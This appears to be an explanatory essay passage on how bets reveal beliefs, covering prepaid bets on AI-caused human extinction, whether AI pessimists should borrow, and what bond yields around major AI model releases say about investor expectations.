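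The economist Jacques Drèze wanted to use such influence. If Mr. Smith could pay to improve his wife's chances, the amount he was willing to pay would be evidence of how he valued the two outcomes. But an expert on the economy can do little to change the next recession. Baccelli argued in 2019 that under certain assumptions choices can identify beliefs even without any influence, because some alternatives to expected utility theory are less exposed to the problem. This does little to help followers of Ramsey or Savage, whose theories assume that people maximize expected utility.

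### Betting rates without beliefs

Robert Nau, a decision theorist at Duke University, thinks there is no need to separate belief from the value of money. He and McCardle treat the fair betting rate for each event as the person's credence in it multiplied by the marginal utility of money if it happens, with the rates rescaled to add up to 1. This extends the small-bet formula to any number of events, and financial economists call the results risk-neutral probabilities. De Finetti saw his neglect of curved utility as an apparent limitation. Nau and McCardle reply that the limitation disappears once the theorem is about these rates, since small bets must be coherent whatever the shape of a person's utility. Nau has since argued that these rates exist but that a numerical measure of belief separate from attitudes to money does not. Baccelli quotes him as saying that true probabilities could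 be revealed only by "unsubstantiated verbal reports".

Nau (1995), in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, argues that a person's small gambles still contain enough information to find her best decision. The ice cream seller's fair quotient for rain is two thirds. Suppose she can make a small investment that gains $3 if it rains and loses $5 if it doesn't. Weighting the dollars by her betting rates gives 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 5, a gain of about 33 cents, so she should accept, and accepting does raise her expected utility. Weighting them by her credence of 0.5 instead gives an expected loss of $1, which would lead her to refuse.

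She can learn from evidence in the same way. If she hears a forecast that is three times as likely when rain is coming as when it isn't, Bayes' rule triples her betting odds on rain, from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1. Her credence rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and applying the formula to this new credence also gives odds of 6 to 1. Nau shows that this update doesn't require identifying her true prior probabilities, as long as she cares about the forecast only for what it indicates about the weather and cannot influence it.

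This is a good account of how a person can decide for herself, but probabilism is about her beliefs, and the theorem now applies only to her betting rates. Other people sometimes need to know her beliefs too. Mr. Smith is a surgeon, and his wife may want his opinion before she agrees to the operation. If he would bet on her death at a quotient of 1/3, she can't tell how likely he thinks her death is unless she also knows how much less money would mean to him without her.

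## Can anyone bet on human extinction from AI?

Money would be worth nothing to anyone after human extinction, so an ordinary bet on extinction doesn't show how likely someone thinks it is. A woman with a credence of 0.9 that AI will kill everyone before 2030 won't pay even a dollar for a bet that pays $100 if it does, and neither will a man who gives extinction one chance in ten thousand.

The economist Bryan Caplan avoids this problem by reversing the order of the payments. In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays immediately, so the pessimist can spend the money before any extinction. If humanity survives, the pessimist repays a larger sum. If the optimist pays $100 now for $200 later, his betting quotient for survival is 0.5.

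### Three prepaid bets

In 2017 Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings if something other than AI ended it.

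Yudkowsky lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky therefore asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival, hoping to exploit what he called Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability". In a comment under the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the idea "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part".

Vasco Grilo describes a second, much larger bet in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). Grilo, a donor who had come to favour animal welfare over work on AI risk, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028. Colbourn expected artificial general intelligence within five years and put the chance of doom if it arrived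 at about 90 per cent. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million per year.

Colbourn also accepted the third bet, which Caplan announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Caplan paid him $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Repaid if humanity survives | Length | Implied real interest rate |
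|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% a year |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3 years 8 months | 21% a year |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | under 4 years | about 19% a year or more |

None of the three has fallen due yet.

### What accepting the bet reveals

Suppose the pessimist receives $1, spends it, and owes k dollars if humanity survives. If his credence in extinction before the deadline is d, he expects to repay (1 − d)k. Ignoring interest, he gains on average if

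d > 1 − 1/k

All three bets have k = 2, so the threshold is one half. Colbourn's probability of extinction was close to that in 2024. Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, so Colbourn expected to lose a little money.

The threshold assumes that a dollar now is worth as much to the pessimist as a dollar after the deadline. If a dollar now is worth v times as much, the condition becomes d > 1 − v/k. A pessimist who can think of little to buy before extinction might have a v of one half, and would need a credence above 0.75. Colbourn thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. His v is therefore above 2, so he should accept the bet whatever his credence.

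Loans complicate the inference further. If the pessimist can borrow for T years at a real interest rate i, he will owe (1 + i)^T for each dollar if humanity survives, and nothing if it doesn't. The bet costs him less than the loan only if

k < (1 + i)^T

His credence in extinction no longer matters, because extinction would cancel either debt. The economist Scott Sumner made a similar point in a comment under Caplan's 2017 announcement, asking how the bet differed from any other loan. Caplan regarded it primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent.

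A commenter on Grilo's post told Colbourn he could do better by borrowing €10,000 and repaying about €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could get loans backed by cryptocurrency at about 10 per cent, though he feared the rate might rise above 15. At 10 per cent he would owe about €14,200 by January 2028, and at 15 per cent about €16,700. Both are less than the €20,000 he owes Grilo, even before that sum is adjusted for inflation.

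We can infer little about Grilo's credence from his acceptance either. He compared the bet with investing in shares, which he expected to return 5 per cent a year after inflation. Shares would also be worthless to him after extinction, so his estimate of one in ten million doesn't affect the comparison. If his alternative had been to give the money to an animal charity immediately, his credence would have mattered only a little, because he would have gained on average at any credence in extinction below about 0.44, allowing for some risk of default.

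### Getting the money back

Over the length of the bet, the shares would increase Grilo's money by about 20 per cent, while full repayment would double it. The bet therefore has a higher expected return than the shares if he can expect to receive more than about 60 per cent of what he is owed. He expected 90 per cent, which lowers his expected return from 21 per cent a year to about 17.

Lending to someone who sincerely expects the world to end is risky, because the more certain he is, the less reason he has to keep money for repayment. Another commenter on Caplan's 2017 post suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to how strongly he believed in the danger. Grilo was reassured that Colbourn's motive was altruistic, and he expected Colbourn to see the world as no more dangerous in 2027 than in 2024.

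Lenders usually protect themselves with collateral, but here it defeats the purpose of the bet. Suppose a pessimist has €20,000 and must lock it all away to guarantee repayment. The optimist gives him €10,000, which he spends. If humanity survives, he hands over the €20,000 and has nothing left. Without the bet, he could have spent €10,000 of his own money and kept the other €10,000. The bet therefore leaves him €10,000 worse off if humanity survives and no better off if it goes extinct.

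The pessimist could come out ahead if he invested the locked-up money and it more than doubled in value. Colbourn hoped to more than double his capital by the deadline if humanity survived. But a pessimist who accepts for that reason is investing with borrowed money, and his acceptance is better evidence of what he expects from his investments than of how likely he thinks extinction is.

Colbourn looked for other kinds of security for larger bets. He considered pledging his house, but was told the contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. Cryptocurrency contracts would have tied up far more than he owed, to allow for falls in the market. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he valued more than the sums at stake, though he accepted that strangers might not take his word.

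### Should pessimists be deep in debt?

Caplan ends his 2026 post by saying that he has never met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thinks pessimists who took their own view seriously "obviously would so borrow".

How much they should borrow depends on how quickly money loses value to them as they spend more. Take a woman with no savings who expects to earn $50,000 a year for another 40 years and whose utility each year is the logarithm of her spending. She thinks the world may end in five years. If it doesn't, she must repay $2 for each dollar she borrowed, spread over the remaining 35 years.

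If her credence in extinction is 0.5, she should borrow nothing, because an extra dollar now would cost her $2 later with probability one half, and a dollar is worth the same to her in both periods. If her credence is 0.9, she should borrow about $412,000. She would spend $132,000 a year until the deadline and, if the world survived, about $26,000 a year afterwards.

If credit were cheaper, she would borrow at lower credences. With an interest-free loan and a credence of 0.5, she would borrow $194,000. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) raises the question of whether to invest in a pension when the risk is much smaller. At a credence of 0.1, even an interest-free loan would raise her spending only to about $55,000 a year before the deadline, compared with $49,000 a year afterwards. She therefore has good reason to keep saving in case she reaches old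 age.

Caplan's challenge also depends on when the pessimist expects extinction. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that AI will kill everyone within 20 years, with the risk spread evenly over that time. She would then be only 18 per cent sure that it will happen in the next four years, so she should turn down a four-year bet that requires her to repay double. If she took it and extinction came in year six, she would have lost the bet despite being right about AI. Colbourn said he would have been more comfortable with a five-year deadline, but accepted a shorter one to make the bet with Grilo happen.

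Someone must also be willing to lend the money. In the discussion of Grilo's bet, Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and to sell a rental house if necessary to pay his debts. The difficulty was guaranteeing repayment. Caplan's later bet with Colbourn was for $250.

Colbourn mainly wanted to reduce the risk and to show publicly that he was serious, rather than to spend the money on a last holiday. A private bank loan would have done little to show his seriousness. Some commenters objected that bets become less informative about beliefs when people accept financially poor ones for publicity. Wanting to be taken seriously can also discourage visible borrowing, since officials may be less likely to trust the judgement of a campaigner who runs up debts she expects never to repay.

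Caplan's charge is fair against someone who is nearly certain of extinction within a few years, can borrow cheaply and has no better plan than to enjoy herself. It is weak against people who have a credence of 0.2 or 0.5 in extinction, or who can't get large loans. Many people can be seriously worried about AI without being nearly certain that they will die early.

### Betting on events that people will survive

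A pessimist can avoid some of these problems by betting that a policy that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres, will pass. If it passes, she has a better chance of living to spend her winnings, and if it fails, she loses money she probably wouldn't have had long to enjoy.

Suppose she has a credence of 0.2 that the moratorium will pass. She thinks humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving with it and a 20 per cent chance without it, and money matters to her only if humanity survives. A dollar is then worth four times as much to her if the moratorium passes, so her fair quotient for a small bet on it is 0.5. She would pay 40 cents for a bet that pays $1, although she thinks it will probably lose. Anyone who thinks the moratorium unlikely can take the other side, whatever they believe about extinction.

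This gives her a reason to trade, but we still can't tell from her price how likely she thinks extinction is. She would bet at the same quotient if she put the chances of survival at 40 per cent with the moratorium and 10 per cent without it. Her overall credence in survival would then be 0.16 instead of 0.32.

She may not know which side to take. If she wants money for reducing the risk from AI, it could be most useful when a decent policy has narrowly passed or failed, because more work could then change the outcome. That work might be unnecessary after a complete success and hopeless after a complete failure. Money for her own use could also matter less after a success if safe AI then made most goods plentiful. The proposal works best for someone who wants to spend her winnings on herself and expects a moratorium to leave the economy much as it is. She also has to lock up her stake until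 the bet is settled, and if she bets that the policy will pass, she gives whoever takes the other side a small financial reason to oppose it.

Other bets are about the economy. Karnofsky thinks AI may transform the world economy for better or worse. Under the bet in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he wins $5,000 if sufficiently dramatic changes occur by the end of 2044. The bet in *growth bet* (2026) is about fast growth in US output per person, and official figures will settle it by about early 2034. Only humans count as persons under its terms, even if government statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

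Somebody will probably be around to collect on a bet that a boom will happen. But a bettor who expects the boom to make her richer will value an extra dollar less if it happens, so the price she is willing to pay for the bet will understate how likely she thinks the boom is.

### Interest rates as a larger bet

A prepaid bet is much like a loan, so the ordinary loan market might contain evidence of what investors expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that it does. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later, or if they expect to be dead. In both cases they lend less or try to borrow more, which raises real interest rates.

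In a simple version of the standard model, with logarithmic utility, the real interest rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, the growth rate of consumption and the yearly probability of extinction. If impatience contributes 1 percentage point and growth 2, with no risk of extinction, the rate is 3 per cent. It rises to 6 per cent if investors expect a 3 per cent yearly risk of extinction, or if they instead expect growth of 5 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the interest rate alone whether investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

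Chow and his co-authors support the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. In an earlier version of the argument, they observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi looked for changes in investors' beliefs around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If news of faster progress made investors expect either a boom or extinction, yields on long-term US government bonds should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

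The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. There was no statistically significant change around the other 13. To check whether chance could explain the pattern, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real dates with thousands of random sets of dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, the overall result was significant at the 5 per cent level after they corrected for testing many bonds. With 30 days on each side, the result for the 17 releases was still significant, but the overall result was not.

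Under a simple economic model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or both by smaller amounts. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi consider these changes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

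Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether beliefs about extreme outcomes could be the whole explanation. They compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones that mature on the same day. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability should move their prices in the same proportion and leave the ratio between them unchanged. But the ratio rose for longer-dated bonds around the releases, so something else must have changed too. They suggest that investors may have come to expect lower inflation.

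Yields may instead have fallen because investors became more hopeful about growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) give this explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a response to an earlier version of the study with 17 releases. They point out that faster growth increases tax revenue much more than government spending, so good news about AI would make US debt safer and investors would accept a lower yield. They calculate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt.

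Andrews and Farboodi reply that the price of insurance against a US government default should also have moved, and they found no strong pattern in it. Caleb Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) suggests another possibility, in which the gains from AI go mostly to people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the interest rate on safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so future dollars are worth more to them and they accept a lower return. In his model, the safe rate falls to almost zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent.

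Real interest rates are no longer low. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that by August 2026 they had reached their highest level in more than a decade across major economies. He attributed the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments, which can raise rates even if no investor expects to die early. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, attributes the rise mostly to government deficits, because long-term US yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply that November.
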